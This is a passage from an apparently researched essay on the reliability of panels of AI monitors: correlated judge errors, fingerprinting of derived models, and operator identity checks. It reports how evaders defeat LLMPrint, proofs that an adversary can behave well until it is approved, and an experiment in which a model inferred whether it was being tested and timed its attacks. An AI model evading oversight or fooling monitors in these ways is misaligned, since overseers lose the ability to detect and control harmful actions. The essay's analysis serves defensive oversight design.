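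On nearly 700 modified versions of five models, LLMPrint was much more reliable than earlier methods. Using only the text of the answers, it identified between 81% and 98% of the versions derived from each model, and wrongly linked at most 1.5% of unrelated ones. Testing from text alone takes about 30,000 queries per suspect model, because the tester must ask each question 100 times to estimate which word the model tends to output.

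Hu and colleagues then took versions of Llama-3-8B that LLMPrint had correctly recognised, and modified them to avoid recognition. LLMPrint still recognised 96.7% of the models when the evader knew only the general idea of the method, 16.7% when the evader knew the method in detail but not the word pairs, and none when the evader had both the prompts and the word pairs.

The value of a test that finds nothing therefore depends heavily on the opponent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for this value. If a test raises an alarm with probability *q*₁ when there is something to find and *q*₀ when there isn't, a result without an alarm multiplies the odds that there is something to find by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). The paper is about tests for harmful behaviour in AI models, but the formula holds for any test.

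The table applies it to LLMPrint's results, assuming that the tester starts with even odds that a suspect derives from Llama-3-8B and that the test raises no false alarms.

| What the evader knows | Share that LLMPrint recognises | Probability that the suspect is a derived model after no match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The general idea | 96.7% | 3% |
| The method, but not the word pairs | 16.7% | 45% |
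| The prompts and the word pairs | 0% | 50% |

In the last row, the tester has learned nothing. An overseer who treats "no match" as proof that two monitors are separate therefore needs to know how well the test works against someone who has prepared for it. Most published accuracy figures come from tests on chatbots that nobody was trying to disguise. A match is still informative if false alarms are rare, so these tests are better at confirming a link than at ruling one out.

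Hu and colleagues also looked at modified models that LLMPrint had missed even though they had not been altered to evade it. Many had become less capable. Versions of one Mistral model lost an average of about 20 percentage points on whichever of three standard benchmarks had dropped most. This suggests that a model changed enough to escape recognition by accident may also be less capable. It doesn't show that deliberate evasion reduces capability as much, because an evader can change only the features the test measures.

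### Rare cases

All these tests use ordinary questions, and the vote an attacker wants to win may be unlike any of them. For example, the company could plant unsafe actions among the cases it sends to its monitors and count how often two monitors both wrongly approve one. Even if it never sees such a joint failure, the monitors could still fail together on the case the attacker cares about.

If the true rate of joint failures is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after *n* trials without a joint failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*, but not that it is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons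 who have not yet seen a particular complication. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of clean trials needed: 29 for a rate below 10%, 299 for a rate below 1%, and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%.

Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of unsafe actions. They will both miss the same action 0.25% of the time if they are independent, and 5% of the time if they are identical copies. If the company plants 300 unsafe actions and the monitors never miss the same one, it can reject the 5% rate, which would produce such a record with a probability of about two in ten million. But the 95% upper confidence bound on the joint miss rate is still 1%, four times the rate for independent monitors. Lowering the bound to 0.25% would take about 1,200 planted actions without a joint miss.

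Similar test cases provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If the company writes its planted actions by varying a few templates, a monitor that handles one variant correctly will probably handle the others too. By Kaur's approximate correction, a set with 25 cases per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between them provides about 29% as much information as it would if the cases were independent. On this estimate, 3,000 planted actions would be equivalent to fewer than 900 independent ones, and the upper bound would be about 0.34% instead of 0.1%.

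The bound also applies only to cases like those in the test. Kaur points out that a spotless record on one mix of cases sets no limit on the failure rate for another mix, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. The failures could all occur in kinds of cases that the test almost never samples but that often come up in real use. For example, results from a thousand planted deletions of temporary files give little evidence of how a monitor would handle a request to delete the only backup of a customer database.

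Drawing test cases at random from real traffic makes the mix realistic, but rare cases stay rare. If one request in 10,000 is the kind an attacker cares about, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of including one. The company also cannot work out in advance how large a sample will be enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) explains that, without assumptions about which inputs are likely, no bound fixed before testing can rule out a large remaining probability of unseen kinds of failure. There could always be many different failures, each too rare to have appeared yet.

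A hostile operator can also behave well until the case that matters, unlike the redirect relays in Tor, which attacked openly. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that testing before approval cannot rule this out. If an evaluator tests a system, approves it permanently and then stops watching, an adversary can behave exactly like an honest system until it is approved. Its test results will be the same as an honest system's, so any test that usually approves honest systems will approve the adversary just as often.

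A longer or cleverer test doesn't change the conclusion, because the results contain no evidence of whether the monitors are independent. The evaluator could avoid the problem by approving no monitors, but then it would have none. Otherwise it has to keep watching after approval or limit what the system can do.

Singh's proof assumes that the adversary can tell when the approval has happened. In an experiment, a language model given only unreliable hints could often work out whether it was still being tested and time its attacks accordingly. A monitor's operator may need no hints, either because a request to delete real backups looks different from a planted one or because the operator is also the person making the request.

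### When several imperfect tests are enough

A defender of these methods can accept all of this and still argue that they don't need to provide perfect proof. Varying the models, instructions, writing style and timing of five monitors takes an attacker more work than registering the same monitor five times. The attacker also has to maintain each disguise for as long as the monitors stay on the panel, and one mistake may expose the whole group. Many attackers will not make this effort, as Xiong and colleagues found in the registries of AI agents.

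The argument is sound, but combining tests that share a weakness helps less than their separate accuracy figures suggest. Suppose one test misses 40% of disguised copies and another misses 50%. If the misses are independent, only 20% of copies escape both. If the company doesn't know how the misses are related, it can say only that between zero and 40% of copies escape both. *R-BED* uses this standard bound for safety controls. At 40%, every copy that escapes the first test also escapes the second, so the second test adds nothing.

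Tests of model, wording and tool use are likely to miss the same attacks, because an operator who builds each monitor separately may pass all three. Account and payment records are less likely to share that weakness. More tests also produce more false alarms. If two tests each wrongly link 5% of unrelated pairs, the company may have to investigate up to 10% of those pairs.

Raising an attacker's costs is enough if the attack then costs more than the attacker would gain. If a convincing disguise for five monitors costs $10,000, it will deter someone who wants to add a few favourable ratings to a product, but not someone who stands to gain a million dollars from the loss of the backups. The consequences of being caught also matter, because an operator who would lose a large deposit or a valuable contract has more reason to stay honest than one who can return the next day under new names.

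Continued checking strengthens the case for using imperfect tests when mistakes are small and the company can discover them afterwards. Singh tested this on an AI agent that handled simulated banking tasks while an attacker tried to make it break security rules. A program counted the violations and shut the agent down permanently once there were too many. This reduced average violations per 24 tasks from 12.00 to 3.81, even though the attacker knew the program's rule and could see its running score. Part of the reduction came from the agent completing only about half of its tasks before the shutdown.

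A company could treat its monitors the same way, checking a sample of past verdicts and removing any monitor whose record becomes too poor. That would suit a panel that sorts thousands of customer complaints, where one wrong verdict does little harm and a person can reverse it. It would not work for the vote on the backups, because the hostile monitors need to win only once, and the backups would be gone before anyone checked the verdicts. For a decision like that, the company needs evidence about who controls the monitors, or a voting rule that remains safe even if several of them share an operator.

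## Measuring how often the monitors make the same mistakes

Even if a different operator runs each of the nine monitors, the company that owns the backups needs to measure how often the monitors make the same mistakes, using cases with known answers.

### From error records to an effective number of votes

For each monitor, the company records a 1 for every case the monitor gets wrong and a 0 for every case it gets right. It then compares these error records two at a time. If two monitors are wrong on shares *a* and *b* of the cases, and both are wrong on a share *c*, their error correlation is

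φ = (*c* − *ab*) / √[*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)]

Suppose two monitors each get 300 of 1,000 cases wrong. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about 90 cases, and φ will be close to 0. If both are wrong on 172, φ is 0.39. If they are wrong on the same 300, φ is 1.

The company should calculate φ separately for safe and unsafe actions. For example, two monitors might each miss half of the unsafe actions and wrongly object to 10% of the safe ones, with their mistakes independent within each group. If half the actions are unsafe, each monitor is wrong 30% of the time, and both are wrong 13% of the time, rather than the 9% expected if their mistakes were independent overall. That gives a φ of 0.19, which comes entirely from mixing safe and unsafe actions.

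Nine monitors make 36 pairs. The company averages the pairs' correlations and converts that average into an effective number of votes, which is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel's nine correlated votes.

The conversion comes from the variance of an average. Suppose *k* monitors all have the same error rate *e*, and every pair has the same correlation φ. Each entry in an error record then has variance *v* = *e*(1 − *e*). The variance of the sum of *k* entries is made up of *k* variances of *v* each and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of φ*v* each. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of their average:

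(*v*/*k*)[1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

The average of *m* independent entries has variance *v*/*m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

*m* falls from *k* to 1 as φ rises from 0 to 1. Kohli measured an average φ of 0.391 among nine models. The denominator is then 1 + 8 × 0.391, or 4.128, so the nine votes are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

Adding more monitors with the same correlation hardly helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here. A hundred such monitors would be worth 2.52 independent votes. Panels of five drawn from Kohli's nine models were worth 1.96 on average, so the other four added only 0.22.

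### Why Condorcet's formula can't use this number

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that a panel's effective number of votes does not predict how accurate its majority will be. The number depends only on the average correlation, while the majority's accuracy also depends on which monitors fail together. Applying Condorcet's theorem to a panel worth 2.8 votes as if it were three independent monitors may therefore give the wrong accuracy for the majority.

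Two panels each have nine monitors that are individually right 70% of the time. In the first panel, five monitors are identical copies and the other four are independent. Ten of the 36 pairs have a correlation of 1 and the rest have 0, for an average of 0.278. The second panel has no copies, but on 27.8% of cases all nine monitors respond to the same clue and give the same verdict, which is right 70% of the time. They judge all other cases independently. The average correlation is again 0.278, so both panels have an effective size of 2.79 independent votes.

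The first panel's majority is right 70% of the time, and the second's is right 84.5% of the time. A majority of three independent monitors would be right 78.4% of the time, which is too high for the first panel and too low for the second.

The effective number is still a useful warning that the raw count overstates the evidence. To measure the majority's accuracy, the company should count how often the majority was right on the known cases.

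### Kohli's nine judges

Kohli tested nine models as judges: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Three of the four tests came from language inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations for a situation. Each question in these three datasets had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as the right answer. The fourth test, RewardBench, asks which of two chatbot replies is better. Kohli used 1,000 questions from each test.

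To estimate what independent voting would have achieved, Kohli measured how often each judge gave each wrong answer on easy, medium and hard questions. A program then drew each judge's vote at random using those rates, independently of the other votes, and took the majority. It repeated this 10,000 times for each question.

| Test | Effective votes | Best single judge | Actual majority | Majority if independent | Shortfall in points |
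| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 22.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 14.0 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 7.6 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 6.8 |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. All nine gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent, so unanimity was much weaker evidence that an answer was correct than it appeared.

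Some of these "errors" may be defensible, because people disagreed about many of the questions. In 22 of the 51 cases that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the 100 people supported the official answer. But ambiguity can't fully explain the errors, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same datasets, assuming the annotators are interchangeable.

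Changing the instructions made little difference. With reworded prompts, a different order of labels or more randomness in the answers, the MNLI panel was worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced this to 1.94. Dropping a judge sometimes helped. The majority was 1.3 points more accurate without Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Other ways of combining the votes closed little of the gap. Kohli tried giving accurate judges more weight, and a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any test. A third method, which gave less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

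### Newer models

Most of Kohli's judges date from 2024 or 2025. Hossain and colleagues tested three newer ones, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of replies from a later version of RewardBench. The judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

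This estimate is rough because a judge that is right 92% of the time makes only about 32 errors on 400 questions. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.42 to 0.68. Kohli's estimates settled after 200 to 300 questions, but those judges were wrong far more often. A company with very accurate monitors needs a larger test, or one with harder cases.

Ten weaker judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of only 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 votes. Pairs of one strong and one weak model had a correlation of just 0.07. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones therefore doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.88 to 3.83. But the majority vote of that panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges from different companies, which were worth only 1.41 votes.

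Even judges of an unusual design can share errors with ordinary language models. Jev is a "decision model", which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) checked how GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged the 84 items on which Jev was most confidently wrong. The three models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the roughly 50% expected if errors were independent. Pooling the judges' verdicts was never significantly more accurate than using the most accurate judge alone.

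The human raters disagreed on most of those items, so some of the repeated answers may be reasonable even though the official label counts them as wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found little sign that bad answer keys were the main problem in numerical estimation. When 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, their errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with less weight on extreme values. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspicious answers changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

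### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

The high correlation among strong judges fits a pattern that two larger studies found in 2025. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. The more accurate the two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even if they came from different companies.

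Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on most questions, so their similarity measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Even after this correction, similarity rose with accuracy.

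Neither study establishes why. Overlapping training data is an obvious possible cause, but nobody outside the companies can check it. Goel and colleagues found that the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and that using a different architecture may not remove it. Hossain and colleagues tested whether further training on human preferences made three small models' errors more alike, but the correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The training was brief, so the test doesn't rule out an effect from the much longer training that commercial models receive.

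Similarity also affects how a monitor judges another AI's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated a small model from its own family 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct. Llama was actually ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A monitor may therefore approve the errors it would have made itself.

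### Legal questions and forecasts

A majority vote can be wrong even when some models on the panel are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

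A few of the hardest questions were unfair. Some asked about a document the models had not received, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself. There were too few of these questions to account for most of the shared errors.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three function as "a single oracle with noise".

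That figure is weak evidence of shared mistakes because of how Spiro defined the error. It is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every forecaster's error includes the same outcome, so even unrelated forecasts produce correlated errors. If half of the events happen and two people each pick a number between 0 and 1 at random, their errors will have a correlation of 0.75. The study may well have found shared mistakes, but 0.77 is not comparable with Kohli's 0.391 and should not go into the formula for effective votes.

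### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the system accepts the majority's output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately prepared versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions from two universities. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), a later account of the experiment, described the individual versions as extremely reliable, but more than one version failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict.

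Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson described it as a test of one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. The result means that designers can't calculate the benefit of voting among programs by multiplying the versions' failure rates together, though voting may still be useful.

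The failure rates required of life-critical software are so low that testing can't show whether software meets them. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argued that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at such rates. The same limit applies to measuring rare joint failures among AI monitors.

The question has become practical again because language models make extra versions of a program easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to generate many programs from one specification. Models now write these programs, and their errors may be more alike than those of separate human programmers.

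### Shared errors do not identify a shared operator

An overseer who relies on error records to identify related monitors can be badly misled. In Kohli's results, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers: Claude and Gemini (0.603), GPT-4o and Claude (0.588), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.564). The correlation was 0.437 for the two OpenAI models and 0.435 for the two Meta models, not much above the average of 0.389 for pairs from different families.

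If an overseer linked only the three most correlated pairs, single-linkage clustering would put Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o in one group and Mistral and DeepSeek in another. None of the three linked pairs shares a developer, and the overseer would miss both pairs that do.

Other studies found that sharing a developer makes little difference. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company gave matching wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often on two leaderboards. Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they gave the same answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

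Actual copies of a model should be easier to spot, but different prompts can hide them. In Bara's experiment, repeated readings by one model had an error correlation of 0.719. Hossain and colleagues gave each of their five small models two different judging formats. On RewardBench, two judges built on the same model had less similar errors than two judges built on different models, by 0.08 on average. On another dataset, the same-model pairs had more similar errors, by 0.19. An overseer who relied only on RewardBench would therefore have been more suspicious of the different-model pairs than of the copies.

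Nearly identical mistakes suggest a common underlying model, though not necessarily a common operator. A correlation of 0.6 isn't enough to suggest either. For example, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

### How much of the correlation is item difficulty?

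Two judges with nothing else in common will both tend to fail on hard questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that earlier studies did not allow for this. They estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty, used these to predict how likely each model was to answer each question correctly, and checked whether the prediction errors were correlated across models. On the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used, most of the apparent similarity between models disappeared. For some pairs, the correlation went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

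Jo and colleagues then showed why this doesn't settle the question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation almost vanished, although these models probably share methods and data. If all the models in a study have the same blind spot, the questions it affects just look difficult. When the researchers added models from other companies, some of which could answer those questions, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also proved that a flexible enough account of question difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement, so an analyst has to decide beforehand what difficulty is allowed to explain.

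Kohli avoided part of this problem by measuring difficulty from human disagreement rather than from the models' own errors. On MNLI, difficulty then explained 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer scale. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty, the average correlation dropped from 0.391 to 0.060. This is good evidence that the judges share more than a tendency to fail on questions that divide people, but it doesn't rule out that some questions are hard for models but not for people.

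The majority was wrong on those 51 MNLI questions whether the questions were hard or the judges shared a blind spot. The cause therefore doesn't change the value of the vote, but it does affect what the company should do next. If certain kinds of deletion are hard for every model, the company can learn to recognise them and send them to a person, while relying on the panel for the rest.

### The average member and the best member

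A panel with correlated errors can still be worth having. Kohli's judges were right on 67.5% of the MNLI questions on average, and their majority on 72.0%. In the Colombian study, the average model was right 74.6% of the time, almost ten points less than the majority. A company that doesn't know which of its monitors is best will therefore usually do better with the panel than with one monitor picked at random. But on a set of questions about safe replies, Hossain and colleagues' three newest judges averaged 71%, while their majority scored 68%.

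The best member often beats the panel, as it did in three of Kohli's four tests and in the Colombian study, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5%. But identifying the best member requires questions with known answers, and the best member on one kind of question may not be the best on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was Kohli's best judge on SNLI and RewardBench, but it was right only 68.3% of the time on MNLI. A company that had chosen it based on its SNLI and RewardBench results would have gotten more accurate answers on MNLI from the full panel of nine.

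## Establishing who runs each monitor

Suppose the company that owns the backups hires two monitoring firms, Alder and Birch. They have different owners, and each signs its verdicts with a key that matches a valid certificate. The certificates correctly show that two operators sent the verdicts, but both firms send every case to the same vendor's model. If the model always gives both firms the same answer, two "safe" votes make it only 70% likely that a deletion is safe, compared with 84.5% for independent monitors of the same accuracy.

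Birch could switch to another vendor's model, but the two models would probably still share some errors. At an error correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli measured among nine models, two "safe" votes would justify about 77% confidence. The company can measure those shared errors using cases with known answers, but it needs evidence from outside the reports to find out who runs each monitor and which model each one uses.

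| Evidence | Whom the company must trust | What it shows about Alder and Birch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified operator account | Whoever checked the firms' documents | Two registered firms supply the monitors |
| Registry entry | The registry, and the bodies that issue domain names and certificates | The holders of two domain names signed the verdicts |
| Proof of personhood | Whoever enrols people | Two different people registered the monitors |
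| Deposit or fee | Whoever holds the money and decides on penalties | Somebody paid for two identities |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, and whoever publishes the list of known software | Which program each firm's server runs, but not the vendor's model |
| Provenance record | Whoever recorded the sources | Whether both verdicts rest on the same log |

### Verified operator accounts

To verify an operator, the company can check an official business register and the operator's bank details and owners, and then sign a contract with it. This takes staff time and delays new operators. The contract can also require each operator to disclose its subcontractors and the models it uses, which would have exposed the vendor that Alder and Birch share.

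A credential can save each customer from repeating these checks. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a system of identification codes for companies and other organisations. McConvey (2026) reports in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* that GLEIF has proposed a verifiable version of these codes, which would show who sent an AI agent, what the agent may do and for how long.

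*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes between credentials that identify a model, a configured agent, a running process, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to an agent. Only delegated authority leads back to someone with legal standing. The paper also cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared access keys, which can't be used to tell which agent sent a message.

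### Agent registries

The Agent Name Service is an open specification that gives an AI agent a name based on an internet domain, such as payments.example.com. Its *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes how other agents can check that the name belongs to the domain, that the registration is current and that the agent holds the right key. These checks stop a stranger from signing verdicts as Alder, but Alder could still register nine domains, which might cost about $100 a year.

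In identity schemes, "Sybil resistance" sometimes means only protection against impersonation. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, prove a theorem called "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance", which shows that nobody can pass as a registered agent without its private key. They acknowledge that the theorem does not cover someone who registers many valid identities, and they rely on registration fees to prevent that. But they also assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers at negligible cost, so the fees can do little to stop one.

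### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is a credential that each person can obtain only once. The issuer might check a passport, a phone number or a credit card. The credential suits an election in which every person has one vote.

The credential doesn't carry over directly to AI agents, because one person may lawfully run many of them, as Moltbook's owners did. A limit of one agent per person would prohibit ordinary uses. Without that limit, the credential shows only that some person runs each agent. Reid and colleagues therefore combine it with a second control, which ties every agent to the person responsible for it and lets others see when several agents share one. If five of the nine monitors are tied to the same person, the company can count them as one voter.

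This still works badly when the operators are companies, because nine employees of one firm could each register a monitor and appear to be nine operators. An attacker could also pay strangers to register. Reid and colleagues add that existing ways of checking for duplicate people are not easy to scale.

### Deposits and fees

A fee or a deposit for each identity makes identities cost money without requiring operators to reveal their names. A deposit costs an honest operator less than a fee, because whoever holds it returns it unless they find a violation.

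Suppose each seat on the panel requires a $10,000 deposit for a month, and borrowing money costs 6% a year. An honest operator pays $50 in interest. Someone who secretly holds five seats pays $250, and also loses the $50,000 in deposits if the company proves it. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected cost is $5,250, which won't deter someone who would gain $1 million from the loss of the backups. For the expected penalty to match that gain, each deposit would have to be $2 million, and an honest operator would pay $10,000 a month in interest.

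Deposits therefore depend on some other way of detecting common control. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) catalogues proposed Ethereum standards, including ERC-8033, which combines deposits with sealed answers from a council of AI agents. Sealing prevents one agent from copying another's answer, but someone who runs several agents can still choose their answers in advance.

### Hardware attestation

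Attestation can show which software a server is running. The company sends the server a fresh random number. A chip in the server computes a hash of the loaded software, then signs both the hash and the random number with a key that the manufacturer built in. The company checks the signature and looks up the hash in a list of known software. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old signed hash.

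Identical hashes of two monitors' weights show that the monitors are copies. Different hashes are much weaker evidence that the models differ, because changing one weight among billions changes the hash but leaves the model's behavior almost identical. The company should therefore treat a model with an unknown hash as a possible copy of one it already has.

Many existing identity systems do not identify a model's weights. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, issues short-lived certificates after checking properties of the process that requests them. Ramil and colleagues point out that SPIFFE identifies the machine or container, not the model running inside it.

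Alder and Birch might each run only a small program that forwards cases to the vendor. Attestation would correctly identify both programs but would not show that they use the same model. The vendor would have to sign each answer with the name of the model that produced it. The vendor could also report whether one customer pays for both accounts, but it may refuse in order to protect its customers' privacy.

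Without attestation, an operator can simply declare a hash. In Ramil and colleagues' scheme, the weights stay secret, so nobody can recompute the hash from a live agent. Instead, a program looks for changes in the agent's behaviour. In their example, an agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, and the program raises an alarm if this changes by more than 45 milliseconds. It would detect a replacement model that took 280 milliseconds but miss one that took 230.

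A cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but Xia and colleagues report that current proof systems cannot verify a language model with 13 billion parameters.

### Provenance records

A provenance record lists the sources and earlier reports behind each verdict, so the company can see when several monitors relied on the same server log.

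*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) gives an exact test for whether two reports are independent. The overseer traces each report back to its original sources and lists those that its policy recognises. The reports pass only if each list contains at least one source and the lists have none in common. If one monitor reads the server log and another reads a summary of it, both reports lead back to the log and fail the test. Without the requirement for at least one source, a report with no recorded sources would count as independent of every other report.

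The record must show what the monitors actually used. Two tools that a designer chose for their diversity may read the same stored data, and when the plan and the record conflict, *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) gives precedence to the record. Under its rules, a shared source prevents monitors from counting as independent support only if an error in that source could reach the conclusion and nothing controls the error. For example, if both monitors read the same log, a wrong list of duplicate backups in it could easily make them approve the deletion, while a wrong office address probably could not.

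Separate sources do not guarantee independent reports either. Bara's examples are two datasets drawn from the same population and two documents that both rely on an unrecorded third. Even a model told only to paraphrase a report may use what it learned in training to correct or add to it, so a complete record for Alder and Birch would include the vendor's model.

A record of who runs each monitor helps only if whoever combines the reports uses it. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two judge models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, counted reports and ignored a note that the reports shared a source. Replacing an instruction with a table of sources helped Llama 3.2 and Gemini Flash, but phi4 ignored the table too. It is safer to have a program group the reports by source before an AI judge sees them.

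### Can admission be open, free and Sybil-resistant?

All of these checks either cost operators something or let somebody turn them away. *Sybil attack vulnerability trilemma* (2024) argues that blockchains cannot avoid this, because no blockchain can be open, free and resistant to Sybil attacks at once. A blockchain records transactions in batches called blocks, and the argument depends on who can get blocks accepted. It uses these definitions:

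- A system is *open* (the paper's term is "strongly permissionless") if newcomers could eventually propose most of the accepted blocks, whatever the existing participants do.
- It is *free* if every action costs a negligible amount of money. Deposits do not count as a cost.
- It is *vulnerable to Sybil attacks* if newcomers could propose most of the accepted blocks at negligible cost, whatever the existing participants do.

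The proof is that newcomers can gain a majority in an open system. If the system is also free, they can do so at negligible cost, which makes the system vulnerable by definition.

Bitcoin is open and resistant but not free, because participants must pay for computing power. Ethereum counts as resistant and free but not open, because existing holders of its currency could together prevent newcomers from acquiring the deposit they need. A system that picks participants at random from identifiers they made themselves is open and free but not resistant, because anyone can improve their chances by making more identifiers.

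The result depends mostly on the paper's definitions. They do not distinguish between newcomers who are one party and newcomers who are many, so a thousand separate people who joined for free and came to propose most of the blocks would count as a Sybil attack. The paper also treats each property as either present or absent, though it acknowledges that real systems have them to different degrees.

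The theorem covers only blockchains, but the informal argument, which goes back to Douceur, also applies to panels of monitors. A company that contracts with nine firms gives up openness, while a marketplace that charges for each seat gives up free entry. Refundable deposits are an awkward case because the paper's definition counts them as free even if hardly anyone can afford them.

### Agent identity standards in 2026

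Most standards for identifying AI agents are still drafts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists their status on 16 August. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, had received a proposal called AIMS for authenticating and authorising agents, but no working group had adopted it. An IETF group was still drafting standards for identifying software that runs across several cloud services. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, already had detailed authorisation rules, last revised on 28 July.

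*Governance by Design* (2026) describes the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched on 17 February to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. An accompanying NIST concept paper covers how to authenticate agents, limit what they may do, and keep records that their owners cannot disown. Otsuka and colleagues note that the concept paper gives no guidance on implementation and that the United States has no federal law on AI identity.

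Industry groups are promoting several alternatives. In April, the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) announced a new name for a "know your agent" framework donated to the foundation. On 10 November, the Linux Foundation (2026) took on the Agent Name Service, with support from 11 organisations. The service's published specifications are still drafts. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) called the competition among agent protocols "a land grab in progress". Xia and colleagues found that only two of the 13 Ethereum standards directly concerned with AI or agents were final, although developers often use drafts in real products.

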